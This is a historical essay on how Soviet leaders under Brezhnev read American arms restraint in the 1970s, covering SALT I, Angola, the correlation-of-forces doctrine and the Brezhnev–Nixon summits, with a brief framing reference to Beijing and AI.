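# How Soviet leaders read American restraint in the 1970s, and what it suggests about Beijing and AI

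## American restraint and the Soviet leaders who judged it

During the 1970s the United States capped or gave up several weapons, took its army out of Vietnam and declined to fight in Angola. Historians still disagree about how the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev, general secretary of the Communist Party from 1964 to 1982, interpreted this restraint. Some hold that Soviet leaders saw it as goodwill, some that they saw it as weakness, and some that they hardly considered it. A similar question now arises about how Beijing interprets American restraint on artificial intelligence.

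Restraint here means not building, deploying or using something that one could. A government may hold back by choice, out of necessity or under an agreement with another government, and observers abroad cannot always tell which.

Most of the American acts belong to détente, the easing of tension between the two countries from about 1969 to 1979. The Russian term, *razryadka*, has the same meaning, but Stackhouse (2013), in *Détente or Razryadka*, argues that the two governments expected different things from the policy. Both wanted arms control and trade. Americans also hoped for better Soviet behaviour at home and in the developing world, but Soviet leaders thought this lay outside the bargain and wanted recognition as an equal. They could therefore sincerely welcome American restraint without feeling obliged to show restraint in Angola.

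### The American acts

| When | What the United States did | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| From 1967 | Held its land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054 launchers | Chosen; negotiated from 1972 |
| 1968–1976 | Let defence spending fall after inflation | Partly the end of the war, partly forced by Congress and rising prices |
| 1969 | Renounced biological weapons | Chosen |
| 1969–1973 | Withdrew its forces from Vietnam | Forced, with a negotiated ending |
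| 1972 | Signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Negotiated |
| 1975–1976 | Banned covert aid to factions in Angola | Chosen by Congress, forced on the president |
| 1976 | Closed Safeguard, its only missile-defence site | Chosen by Congress |
| 1977 | Cancelled the B-1 bomber | Chosen |
| 1978 | Deferred the neutron weapon | Chosen, with a condition attached |

The labels in the last column are rough, and several of them need an argument.

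In 1967 the United States stopped at 1,054 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and 656 for submarine missiles. It had added to neither by May 1972, when it signed SALT I, the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. During the two and a half years of talks, the Soviet ICBM force grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500, according to the State Department narrative in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The Interim Agreement, the part of SALT I that covered offensive missiles, then froze silos for five years at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. With submarine missiles included, the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* gives the Soviet Union 2,348 launchers and the United States 1,710.

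That looks like a large concession on paper, but the United States may have given up much less in practice. It had no ICBMs under construction when the agreement was signed, according to a summary from the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from the same month as the signing, acknowledge that apart from new warheads for the Poseidon missile, the country had no active submarine-missile programme when the talks began, while the Soviet programme was producing eight or nine submarines a year. So the freeze capped a Soviet programme in full production and an American one that barely existed. Washington saw this as a reason to sign, but Moscow could conclude from the same facts that the Americans were trading away missiles they had no plans to build.

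The renunciation of biological weapons is the cleanest case of a free choice. Richard Nixon announced it on 25 November 1969 without asking Moscow for anything, and the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) gives the text of the order: the United States would renounce lethal and incapacitating biological methods alike, confine its programme to defensive research and dispose of its stocks. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) puts the decision down to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors, none of which amounts to compulsion. The order also left room for doubt. It allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents where defence required it, and it kept a chemical arsenal for retaliation. (The Soviet Union went on to expand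 its own biological programme in secret.)

The ABM Treaty allowed each side two missile-defence sites with 100 launchers apiece, and in 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each. *SALT Treaties* notes that agreement was easier because both sides doubted that the available systems were cost-effective. Neither gave up something it badly wanted. The full American plan called for twelve complexes. The army finished one, Safeguard, at Grand Forks in North Dakota, and declared it fully operational on 1 October 1975, but Congress shut it within months. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977) reports that the army removed the missiles, kept the radar for early warning, and, on the defense secretary's orders, pursued research that would preserve the option of building a defence later.

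The defence appropriations act for fiscal 1976, which closed Safeguard, also cut off American aid to factions in Angola. Voteview's *94th Congress > Senate > Vote 611* (1975) records the Senate's vote of 54 to 22, on 19 December 1975, to limit American activity there to gathering intelligence. Angola was passing from Portuguese rule into a civil war, with Soviet arms and Cuban troops on one side. The American stake was small. The *Clark Amendment article*, a history of the episode, reports that the covert subsidy rose from $100,000 a year for one faction to $14 million for two in the summer of 1975, and Time put the aid at issue in the vote at $37 million. A second amendment, by Senator Dick Clark, extended the ban that winter.

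Congress chose this restraint and the president opposed it, so whether it was a choice depends on whom one means by "the United States". In *Remarks on Senate Action To Prohibit United States Assistance to Angola*, Ford (1975) called the vote "a deep tragedy" and asked how the greatest power in the world could let the Soviet Union operate in Angola with impunity. He also insisted that nobody had proposed sending American forces. A Soviet official who read those remarks knew that the White House had wanted to continue the aid but could not.

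The United States had less choice about withdrawing from Vietnam. Its combat role shrank over four years, from Nixon's first withdrawals in 1969 to the Paris accords of January 1973, and it sent no forces back when South Vietnam collapsed in April 1975. Although the exit was negotiated, the war's cost and unpopularity had settled the direction of American policy well before the accords were signed.

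The fall in defence spending is the easiest of these acts to misread, because the early part of it came from the Vietnam War ending. The OSD Historical Office's *Countering the Soviet Buildup and Inflation*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, reports that the defence budget fell from $110.5 billion in fiscal 1968 to $85 billion in fiscal 1973, in constant dollars. Over the same years, the cost of the war fell from $35.2 billion to $7.3 billion, while the rest of the budget rose slightly, from $75.3 billion to $77.7 billion.

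The later part of the decline came from a squeeze on everything else. *US Military Expenditures, 1968-78*, a table drawn from the yearbooks of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, shows spending falling from $78.4 billion in 1973 to $71.0 billion in 1976, at constant 1973 prices. As a share of national output, it fell from 9.3 per cent in 1968 to 5.1 per cent in 1978. The defence secretaries resisted this, but in February 1973, 42 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the Pentagon spent too much and only 8 per cent that it should spend more. Congress cut accordingly, and inflation turned the nominal increases of fiscal 1974 and 1975 into real reductions. According to the OSD Historical Office, real growth of 5 per cent returned in fiscal 1977, after Soviet conduct in the Middle East and Angola had helped to reverse public opinion.

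Jimmy Carter, president from January 1977, cancelled production of the B-1 bomber that June, preferring to arm older bombers with cruise missiles. On 7 April 1978 he also deferred production of the neutron weapon, a small nuclear warhead with less blast and more radiation, meant for use against Soviet tanks in Europe. His *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* (Carter, 1978) tied the final decision to Soviet restraint in arms programmes and deployments, but ordered work to proceed on the missile warhead and the artillery weapon that could take the neutron components later. Viola, in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, concludes that Carter judged the political damage greater than the military gain. Ronald Reagan ended the deferral in 1981 by producing the weapons and keeping them in storage (*The Neutron Bomb*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

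### What the United States went on building

The most important exception to American restraint was MIRV, which put several separately aimed warheads on one missile. The Interim Agreement limited launchers but not warheads or bombers, so an arsenal could still grow under a fixed number of launchers, and the American one did. By 1979, according to the figures that the two governments exchanged for the SALT II treaty, 550 of the 1,054 American ICBMs and 496 of the 656 submarine missiles carried multiple warheads. The 550 ICBMs were Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each, so the launchers that had held 1,054 warheads in 1967 held about 2,150 in 1979. The number of warheads on submarine missiles grew by a larger factor. Citing the ceiling of 1,054 launchers as proof of American restraint leaves out the doubling of ICBM warheads.

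The *Special SALT BriefNotes* also list a new missile submarine, then called ULMS and later Trident, which planners hoped to bring forward from the 1980s to 1978 or 1979. The navy sent the first Trident missiles to sea in 1979, on older submarines. Cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that fly under radar, went from design to production in the same decade. In December 1979 the NATO allies agreed to base hundreds of them in Western Europe. The United States kept its lead in long-range bombers.

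Moscow could see all of this because Congress debated budgets and weapons in the open. A Soviet specialist who followed the debate on Angola could also follow the one on Trident. According to the National Security Archive's *Global Competition and the Deterioration of U.S.-Soviet Relations, 1977-1980*, when Brezhnev met Carter at Vienna on 16 June 1979, he contrasted the success of the strategic arms talks with the West's "ever increasing outlays" and continuing military build-up. Any account of how Soviet leaders read American restraint has to allow that they may have doubted there was much of it.

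### Who judged in Moscow

Formally, it was up to the Politburo to judge American restraint. This committee of about fifteen men, chaired by Brezhnev, ruled the Soviet party and state. A few members had far more influence than the others on foreign and military questions. Andrei Gromyko had been foreign minister since 1957. Yuri Andropov ran the KGB, which supplied much of the secret intelligence. Mikhail Suslov oversaw ideology, so he had a say in whether a policy towards the capitalist world was consistent with doctrine. Dmitri Ustinov, who had spent his career in the arms industry, became defence minister in April 1976 after Marshal Andrei Grechko died.

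These leaders differed in how much they wanted détente. Stackhouse relays the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that the Second World War had convinced Brezhnev that such a conflict must never happen again. In Zubok's view, however, hard-liners suspicious of détente remained a majority on the Politburo, and the military build-up helped to keep them content. On that account, the build-up was partly a concession to the hard-liners that let Brezhnev pursue détente.

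Brezhnev's own judgement also mattered less as the decade went on. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains a study that the Pentagon contractor BDM prepared in 1995 from interviews with former Soviet officers, analysts and weapons makers. The study describes Brezhnev's health as failing from the early 1970s, and his sinking into inactivity after a massive stroke in January 1976. "Inactivity" must be too strong, since he still chaired meetings and went to Vienna. Even so, his statements after 1976 are weaker evidence of his own views, and better evidence of what Gromyko, Andropov, Ustinov and the aides who drafted his papers could agree on.

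Below the Politburo, the General Staff planned for war and worked out what forces the plans required. The Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials as the VPK, ran weapons development and production. The leadership formally directed both. But according to the chapter *Soviet foreign policy from détente to Gorbachev, 1975–1985* (2010), in a Cambridge history of the Cold War, Brezhnev and the Politburo rarely argued with the VPK's decisions. The BDM interviewees described industrial chiefs who delivered more weapons than the armed services had asked for, and design bureaus that competed to build different missiles for the same mission. General Makhmut Gareev recalled that when Ustinov took over the Defence Ministry, the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy".

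Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded that industry had this much power over force levels. His caution seems fair, because officers who had lost budget fights to the industrialists had reason to blame them. The question matters because, if factories and design bureaus set the pace of Soviet armament, the missiles would have arrived on much the same schedule whatever the Politburo thought of American motives.

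Two other bodies interpreted the United States for the leadership but made no decisions. The Central Committee's International Department, under Boris Ponomarev, handled foreign communist parties and liberation movements, which gave it a direct interest in places like Angola. The USA Institute, an academic centre headed by Georgi Arbatov from its founding in 1967, studied American politics and advised the leadership. Its staff understood the difference between a president's position and a Senate majority's, but it is hard to establish whether that knowledge reached the leaders. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, had a more reliable channel. He reported his private talks with Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, by telegram to Brezhnev, Gromyko and other Politburo members.

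### Four readings of restraint

Soviet leaders could have concluded that their rival was holding back because it wanted less conflict (the *goodwill reading*). A leader who saw the ABM Treaty this way would think further agreements worth pursuing and might accept some limits on his own side to get them.

On the *weakness reading*, the rival holds back because it can no longer do otherwise. The Senate's vote on Angola is the obvious example. Soviet theory could explain such retreats by the "correlation of forces", its estimate of the overall balance between socialism and capitalism. A leader who holds this reading can still be friendly. He may welcome the rival's decline, sign treaties with it and expect them to last precisely because the rival has no better option. Friendly Soviet words about détente are therefore not enough to show that Soviet leaders saw American restraint as goodwill.

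Unlike the other readings, the *irrelevance reading* is mainly a claim about how little Soviet leaders' beliefs about American restraint mattered. They may not have noticed the restraint, may have noticed it but disbelieved it, or may have believed it but concluded that Trident and the warhead count outweighed it. In each case, Soviet policy would have been the same without the restraint.

On the *self-serving reading*, the rival proposes restraint to hold the other side back and keep its own advantage. This suspicion predated the 1970s. In 1964, when the United States was far ahead, Moscow turned down an American proposal to freeze missile numbers. The freeze would have been a form of restraint, but it would also have preserved the American lead.

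Soviet leaders could differ in how they read American restraint, and one leader could hold more than one reading. Arbatov might have seen goodwill where Grechko saw a trick, and the same Politburo member could take the ABM Treaty as good sense and the fall of Saigon as decline. Soviet behaviour alone does not show which reading leaders held. Leaders who thought the Americans weak would be expected to continue the missile build-up, but so would leaders who thought them devious and leaders who had handed the matter to the VPK and were not thinking about American restraint at all. To choose between these explanations, historians need to know what people in Moscow said and believed, so the quality of the record is unusually important.

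### What the sources can show

The Politburo's own records come closest to showing what Soviet leaders thought. They include protocols, which record decisions, and working transcripts, which give a note-taker's version of who said what. They were written at the time by people who did not expect outsiders to read them, but they do not capture candid conversation. The National Security Archive, for instance, lists the protocol of a session on 8 June 1978 with the text of Brezhnev's speech attached, and notes that Gromyko had primed him. Colleagues seldom contradicted a general secretary's prepared text, so silence in the transcript may mean agreement, caution or boredom. Records from allied capitals provide a partial check. For example, the East Germans kept their own account of Ponomarev's talk with one of their officials in February 1978.

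Diaries record doubts that no official would have voiced at a meeting. The fullest is by Anatoly Chernyaev, a deputy to Ponomarev in the International Department, whose published entries begin in 1972. He observed the leaders closely and drafted documents for them, but he was not on the Politburo and was more liberal than most of the men he described.

Historians rely heavily on the memoirs of Dobrynin, the diplomat Georgy Kornienko, Brezhnev's aide Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov and Karen Brutents of the International Department. All of these books were published after the Soviet Union collapsed, so the four men wrote knowing the outcome, and several had their own part in failed policies to explain. Stackhouse shows one way around this problem for Dobrynin by using transcripts of his telephone calls with Kissinger, which record what the two men said at the time rather than how either later summarised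 it.

Interviews share the faults of memoirs and add some of their own. BDM's analysts admitted that time distorts memory and that people recall selectively, but argued that interviewers can ask about the reasons for decisions, which archives rarely contain. One general interviewed for the study remembered a command exercise in 1972 at which briefers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When Brezhnev was asked to push a button, he "trembled" and wanted Grechko's assurance that it was only an exercise. If true, the story is better evidence of his fear of war than any communiqué, but it rests on one man's memory some twenty years later.

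By contrast, the dates and wording of articles in Soviet journals, such as the USA Institute's monthly, are certain, but it is unclear whether the writers meant what they wrote. Every article passed a censor, and the writers knew that American analysts read their work. The articles reliably show the range of opinion that the authorities would permit in print, which is useful when that range shifts.

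Much of the material historians now use came out in the early 1990s, when Boris Yeltsin's government released party files for a court case over its ban on the Communist Party. Access has since narrowed. The Russian Presidential Archive, which inherited the Politburo's most sensitive papers, releases them selectively. The foreign intelligence service keeps its files closed, and outside researchers cannot see most of the General Staff's and the VPK's records from the Brezhnev years. As a result, historians can read parts of what the Politburo said about Carter, but to explain a particular missile programme they depend largely on what retired officers and engineers chose to remember.

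## How the correlation of forces explained American restraint

Soviet books and journals of the 1970s usually explained American restraint by the "correlation of forces" (*sootnoshenie sil*) between socialism and capitalism. On this account, the United States held back because the world had changed and left it little choice. In a study for the Pentagon's research agency, *The Soviet Concept of the "Correlation of Forces"*, the American analyst Michael Deane (1976) traced the idea through Soviet speeches and articles. He wanted to know what Soviet writers counted when they estimated the correlation and whether anyone in Moscow used the estimate to make policy, and he made more progress on the first question.

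### From Lenin to parity

The phrase "correlation of forces" is older than the Soviet state, and in the early years it could justify retreat as easily as advance. In January 1918 Lenin wanted to accept Germany's harsh peace terms. He told Bolsheviks who preferred a revolutionary war that they were disregarding "the objective correlation of class forces", since the Russian peasantry was in no position to fight one. His colleagues chose Trotsky's plan of leaving the war without signing a treaty. The Germans attacked a week after Trotsky announced it, and Lenin got his treaty by threatening to resign. He told the congress that ratified the treaty that the correlation between revolutionary and reactionary classes abroad had made the defeat unavoidable.

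Later leaders mostly saw the correlation as moving in their favour. In September 1947 Andrei Zhdanov, Stalin's chief spokesman on ideology, declared that the war had "sharply changed" it in favour of socialism, although the Soviet economy was exhausted and only the United States had atomic bombs. Nikita Khrushchev, Brezhnev's predecessor, argued in 1956 that the correlation had changed so much that war with capitalism was no longer inevitable, and he expected economic growth to settle the contest. In his party programme of 1961, he promised that the Soviet Union would produce more per head than the richest capitalist countries by 1970. The country missed that target, and when Soviet writers announced a new shift around 1970, they attributed it mainly to missiles.

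They counted this as the third great shift in the world correlation, after the Revolution of 1917 and the spread of socialist states after the Second World War. They dated it to about 1969–1970, when the Soviet Union reached parity, or rough equality, with the United States in strategic nuclear forces. Kanet and Kempton (1985), in *Western Europe in Soviet Global Strategy*, point out that military factors were critical in all three shifts. This fits poorly with the standard Soviet line that the correlation depended on much more than military strength.

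Soviet writers insisted that the "correlation of forces" was not the Western "balance of power", and official translators avoided translating it that way. According to Deane, these writers complained that Western theorists treated states rather than classes as the contestants and gave military power too much weight. They also thought the Western idea favoured the status quo. Sh. Sanakoyev, a Soviet specialist on international relations, objected that it assumed far more stability than existed in the world.

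On a balance-of-power view, a rival that stops building weapons when the two sides are roughly equal may be content with equality, and both governments can try to preserve it. A Soviet theorist saw equality as only one point on the way from capitalism to socialism, and so would conclude that a United States that stopped there had run out of ways to stay ahead.

### What went into the estimate

Georgi Shakhnazarov, a party official and political scientist, published one of the most detailed lists of criteria in February 1974 in *Kommunist*, the party's theoretical journal. He sorted them into four groups, and the table below gives the main criteria in each. The last column, which is not Shakhnazarov's, illustrates what an analyst could have entered for the United States in the mid-1970s.

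| Group | Main criteria | A possible American entry, about 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Output per head, productivity, growth, industrial production, skills of the workforce, science | The recession of 1973–1975 |
| Military | Quantity and quality of weapons, firepower, soldiers' morale, training of commanders, doctrine | Parity in missiles; an army recently back from Vietnam |
| Political | Breadth of the state's social base, relations between government and legislature, ability to take decisions, public support for policy | Congress's vote to end covert aid in Angola |
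| Movements | Size, influence among the public, standing in national politics, cohesion | Protest against the Vietnam War |

Shakhnazarov's list is a list of capacities. The item closest to a rival's intentions is military doctrine, and it is listed as a measure of fighting strength. An American senator who voted to end the aid to Angola may have thought he was making a moral or prudent choice, but an analyst using the list would have recorded the vote under relations between government and legislature, as a sign that Washington was finding it harder to act.

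The economic side of the estimate was the "general crisis of capitalism", a long decline that Soviet theorists dated from the First World War. At a conference of two Moscow institutes in July 1975, one speaker called the recession then under way the deepest since the early 1930s. But Soviet economists did not predict a collapse. Speakers at the conference disagreed about whether the worst had passed, and one economist described the crisis as "cyclical and therefore transient". On that view, any American restraint that came from tight budgets might end when the economy recovered.

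Shakhnazarov acknowledged that his scheme only allowed an analyst to estimate the correlation in one area or at one moment, and to make short-term forecasts. He called the correlation in the world as a whole "incomparably more complex", because it was hard to say how many factors went into it and some of them behaved unpredictably. Deane inferred that Soviet leaders could be fairly systematic about a single region, or about a single factor such as strategic weapons, but judged the whole world largely by feel.

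Part of the unpredictability came from what Shakhnazarov called "wandering" values, forces that had not settled on a side in the class struggle and could tip the outcome of a particular event. Deane suggests Egypt in the Middle East crisis and liberal parties in capitalist countries as examples. By that standard, the American liberals who voted against missile defence and covert aid were wandering values. A Soviet analyst could welcome their votes without expecting them to vote the same way next time.

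Sanakoyev's list of factors that mattered but were hard to measure included divisions within Western leaderships over cooperation with the socialist countries. American willingness to negotiate was therefore both an effect of the correlation and part of it. A Soviet writer could count the same concession twice, first as proof that the correlation had shifted and then as part of the shift.

### From Soviet strength to American restraint

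Brezhnev endorsed the argument on 14 June 1974, in a speech before the elections to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. The elections decided nothing, but according to the CIA's *The Election Speeches for the Supreme Soviet*, the speeches let each leader set out his own emphasis in public, and the highest-ranking spoke last. Brezhnev, who closed the series, said that several years earlier the leadership had assessed the overall correlation of forces and found "a real possibility of securing a radical turnabout in the international situation", by which he evidently meant détente.

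The rest of what Brezhnev said about the United States was friendly. American diplomats reported in the State Department's *Telegram 9209 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that he had praised the existing limits on strategic arms, urged an agreement to restrain new weapons, and offered to limit or halt underground nuclear tests. He saw no contradiction between claiming that the world was moving in the Soviet Union's favor and asking the Americans for more treaties.

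Soviet specialists attributed American restraint to the growth of Soviet power, and above all to parity. With parity, they reasoned, Washington could no longer get its way by threatening force. D. Tomashevsky argued in January 1975 that American leaders, after failing for a quarter of a century to secure strategic superiority, had come to acknowledge a "nuclear deadlock" and accept an equilibrium by agreement. That October Genrikh Trofimenko, who studied American strategy at the USA Institute, wrote that the American ruling class had realized how little it could influence events by military means and had begun a "reappraisal of values".

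In the Soviet account, a change in American policy depended on people in Washington noticing that the old policy no longer worked. Soviet writers called these people "realists". The realists had to contend with militarists and arms makers who wanted the old policy back. When the realists prevailed, the United States negotiated and accepted limits on its weapons, and Soviet writers took this as confirmation that Soviet strength had left the United States no alternative. One Soviet article, translated in JPRS's *Translations on USSR Political and Sociological Affairs*, an American government series, called détente the "necessary result" of developments that had changed the correlation of forces.

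The realists are the only part of this argument where American choices could matter. A Soviet official who accepted every step could still wonder whether the next president would be a realist, and the specialists disagreed about how long realists would stay dominant. The CIA's *Changing Soviet Perceptions of World Politics and the USSR's International Role* (1975) reported that Moscow thought Washington had changed course because its old policy was becoming less effective and too expensive. According to the paper, the main question for Soviet policy-makers was whether the new attitude would last, and they did not consider their recent gains irrevocable, unlike those in Eastern Europe. The paper infers Soviet views from outside and cites no evidence for these claims, but it describes leaders who were less sure of themselves than the writers in the journals.

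The argument could also support more than one Soviet policy. If Soviet missiles had produced American restraint, one lesson was to build more missiles. Kanet and Kempton argue similarly that détente gave the Soviet Union no less reason to repair its weaknesses, since the struggle continued by other means. Yet Brezhnev invoked the same assessment in a speech calling for limits on new weapons. He could have reasoned that once the Americans had accepted parity, the Soviet Union should secure it in a written agreement.

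According to Deane, Soviet writers generally cited SALT I as proof that the shift in the correlation of forces had compelled the United States to modify its "aggressive plans". They cited it alongside the Nixon Doctrine of 1969, under which the United States expected its Asian allies to supply most of the manpower for their own defence.

The launcher totals seem to support them, since the United States accepted a ceiling well below the Soviet one. A Soviet theorist would explain that the United States, which had long relied on superiority, accepted this because it could no longer regain superiority without sacrifices it was unwilling to make.

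The dates fit the theory less well, because the United States stopped adding launchers in 1967, two or three years before the Soviet date for parity. Parity may explain why Washington signed in 1972, but it cannot explain why Washington had already stopped building. A defender of the theory could reply that American planners saw parity coming, or that the Vietnam War was using up the money. Either may be true, but if the theory can also count expected shifts and distant wars as causes, it becomes hard to name an act of restraint that it could not explain.

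The American concession was also smaller than the launcher totals suggest, because of MIRV.

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons fits the theory less well. It came in November 1969, when the theory would predict concessions, but the Soviet missile force did not oblige him to make it. A Soviet writer would have had to explain it by public protest, which Sanakoyev did count among the factors in the correlation of forces.

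### An invented example

A small calculation shows why the theory left so little room for goodwill. The numbers are invented and describe no actual Soviet leader.

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 30% chance that America is benign and a 70% chance that it is hostile. He also thinks there is an 80% chance that a benign America would show restraint. How much he learns from seeing restraint then depends on how likely he thinks a hostile America would be to show it.

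If he believes that a hostile America would be cornered, he expects it to hold back as well, say with probability 0.7. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives his new probability that Washington is benign:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.73 ≈ 0.33

He has hardly moved. Now suppose he believes that a hostile America would still have the means to press its advantage, and would hold back with probability only 0.1:

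(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

The American act and the leader's initial suspicion are the same in both cases. The only difference is his estimate of what a hostile America could safely do, which the correlation of forces was supposed to provide.

Five acts of restraint would raise the first leader's belief only to about 0.46, even if each act were independent of the others. Several of the American acts were not independent, since they shared the same causes, an unpopular war and tight budgets. To persuade him, the United States would have needed to send a *costly signal*, an act that a hostile state, even a cornered one, would lose too much by imitating.

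The calculation changes if the leader is unsure whether a hostile America is cornered. Suppose he assigns a probability of 0.3 to a benign America, 0.35 to a hostile and cornered one, and 0.35 to a hostile one that is still free to act. The chances of restraint are the same as before (0.8, 0.7 and 0.1). After he sees restraint, the three probabilities become 0.46, 0.47 and 0.07. He now thinks better of American intentions and worse of American strength, and his evidence justifies both changes. An act that Americans meant as goodwill could therefore lead a Soviet leader, reasoning honestly, to believe more strongly in American decline.

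The Soviet inference was not irrational in itself. A leader with good evidence that his rival is cornered should give it little credit for restraint. He goes wrong if that evidence is mostly the restraint itself, because then he is counting the same evidence twice. Moscow had separate evidence about missiles, since Soviet officers could count their own. The belief that American society was losing its will had to depend much more on acts like the Angola vote.

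### Guide or decoration

This matters for Soviet policy only if leaders used the estimate to make decisions. They may have decided on other grounds and then described the result in the approved vocabulary. Deane favoured the view that they used it, and called the concept a "time-honored methodological tool". But he admitted that he could not tell how far the claims published about the shift of 1969–1970 reflected an official reassessment. Brezhnev's remark of June 1974 implies that there was one, though he was explaining, several years later, why his own policy had been wise.

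Deane counted how often Brezhnev used the phrase "correlation of forces." In the foreign-policy sections of his reports to the party congresses, Brezhnev did not use it in 1966 or 1971, but did in 1976. In his collected speeches and articles from October 1964 to March 1974, it almost disappears after 1968. The timing is odd because the most important shift in a generation was supposed to have happened in the next two years. Deane guessed that Brezhnev was avoiding a term with overtones of conflict that critics of détente could easily attack. If so, we can learn little from the count about how he reasoned.

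The evidence from journals is also inconclusive. For 1975, Deane found 5.3 uses of "correlation of forces" per hundred pages in the leading Soviet journal of international affairs, 4.3 in *Asia and Africa Today*, and about 2.5 in both *Kommunist* and the USA Institute's monthly. Because the most scholarly journal used the phrase most, he saw a tentative sign that the concept was more than a slogan for popular consumption. But a magazine about the developing world came second, and the specialists on the United States, who had the most reason to weigh American strength, had one of the two lowest rates.

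Richard Pipes, the Harvard historian who had supervised Deane's work, came to a more sceptical view. In *"Correlation of Forces" in Soviet Usage*, Pipes and Zuehlke (1978) argue that if the global estimate were a real assessment, Soviet leaders would sometimes have to concede that the correlation was moving against them and admit to more than minor difficulties at home. They could do neither without casting doubt on the final victory of socialism. Pipes and Zuehlke therefore conclude that the global version was "not a fundamental tool" of Soviet assessment and mainly expressed a conviction that history was on the party's side. Pipes took a dark view of Soviet aims, so he had no obvious motive to play the concept down.

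They do not conclude that Soviet leaders were insincere, since a leader may sincerely believe a statement he is also obliged to make. They argue that even Zhdanov's boast of 1947 makes some sense from Moscow's perspective, because the Soviet army had occupied most of Eastern Europe and Britain had lost its commanding position as a result of the war.

Kanet and Kempton find the same weakness in the doctrine. Soviet writers often discussed setbacks in detail, but outside the theory, which had no place for an event as large as the split with China. Yet the leaders clearly worried about China, which the CIA paper put first among the "storm clouds" on their horizon. They must have privately judged the balance to be less favourable than in their published accounts. Lenin's argument of 1918 would also have passed the test that Pipes and Zuehlke set, because he concluded from an unfavourable correlation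 that Russia had to accept a humiliating peace. The concept had once been useful for assessment, but seems to have lost much of that use once a favourable trend became doctrine.

Pipes and Zuehlke think regional estimates, by contrast, almost certainly had some practical meaning, because the leadership drew on specialists in the government and the Academy of Sciences for forecasts about particular places. Whether Washington would fight in Angola was a narrow enough question for such a forecast, but whether American restraint in general came from weakness was too broad. Soldiers use a still narrower term, the "correlation of forces and means", and *Russian Assessments and Applications of the Correlation of Forces and Means*, by Reach, Kilambi and Cozad, examines how the Russian military uses it today.

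Later scholars have focused more on perceptions of power than on the phrase "correlation of forces." In *The Elusive Balance*, Wohlforth (1993) compares how Moscow and Washington perceived the balance of power between 1945 and 1989, and includes a chapter on détente and the correlation of forces in the 1970s. In *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, Trachtenberg (2014) takes up Wohlforth's work to ask whether considerations of power mattered more than ideology in the later Cold War.

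If they did, it hardly matters how often Brezhnev used the phrase "correlation of forces". Any government in Moscow, Marxist or not, would have compared its strength with that of the United States and asked whether American restraint reflected a change in their relative strength. It could have made the inference in the invented example without Marxist doctrine. The doctrine could add confidence that American decline was permanent, but on the CIA's evidence the leaders were less certain of that than their theory required.

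## The case that Moscow saw goodwill

Brezhnev's dealings with Richard Nixon suggest that he believed in American goodwill, even though the doctrine of the correlation of forces left little room for it. On this view, Brezhnev expected Nixon's government to keep its bargains, and he risked his own standing on that expectation. He could still doubt that capitalism had become benign, as long as he thought that the people then running the United States were holding back partly by choice and that he could make agreements with them while they stayed in power.

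### Brezhnev and Nixon

Brezhnev had an excuse to cancel his first summit with Nixon. In April 1972, a month before Nixon was due in Moscow, American bombers attacking North Vietnam accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships, according to the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018). On 8 May Nixon announced that the United States was mining Haiphong, a vital supply port for the North. Brezhnev still received him two weeks later. This shows how much he wanted the summit, but he could have wanted it mainly for trade or recognition, without trusting Nixon.

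Chernyaev, the diarist in the International Department, read the transcripts of the talks to draft a speech about them for Brezhnev. The National Security Archive's *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary, 1972* (2012) describes him as impressed by how little ideology they contained. He wrote that "we've crossed the Rubicon" and that May 1972 would begin "an era of convergence". That prediction would have been unsuitable for an official speech because Soviet ideologists condemned the idea that the two systems would grow alike.

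Brezhnev's colleagues were less enthusiastic. In the first half of 1973, as he prepared to visit the United States, the leadership argued about how he could befriend the imperialists and still expect people to take the class struggle seriously. According to the National Security Archive's *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary, 1973* (2013), Mikhail Suslov, the chief ideologist, held that détente changed nothing in that struggle and opposed any rapprochement. Brezhnev went anyway, and Chernyaev compared the visit's importance for Europe's future to that of the victory over Hitler.

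The diary is good evidence that someone close to Brezhnev saw a historic change, but weaker evidence of what Brezhnev believed. Chernyaev says in his preface to the Russian text, which the National Security Archive holds, that he added later reflections to the original entries. The Archive's editors find two irreconcilable desires in his portrait of Brezhnev: to preserve the Soviet system intact, and to cooperate with the West to prevent a world war and attract trade and investment. Brezhnev could have had both desires whatever he thought of American motives.

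Brezhnev spoke warmly in 1973. On 16 June the New Zealand newspaper The Press, in *BREZHNEV DECLARES* (1973), quoted him as saying that Nixon "merits my profound respect". The Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log*, an archivists' list of topics from a recorded conversation on 18 June, includes the "importance of confidence" and letters about the summit that Soviet citizens had sent to the Central Committee, one containing poetry. On 22 June the two men signed an agreement on preventing nuclear war, which Brezhnev said was of "historic significance", according to The Press' *Brezhnev surprise at end of summit* (1973). But guests usually praise their hosts, and Brezhnev had come for American money, know-how and equipment, as Time's *The Soft-Sell of the Soviets' Top Salesman* pointed out that summer.

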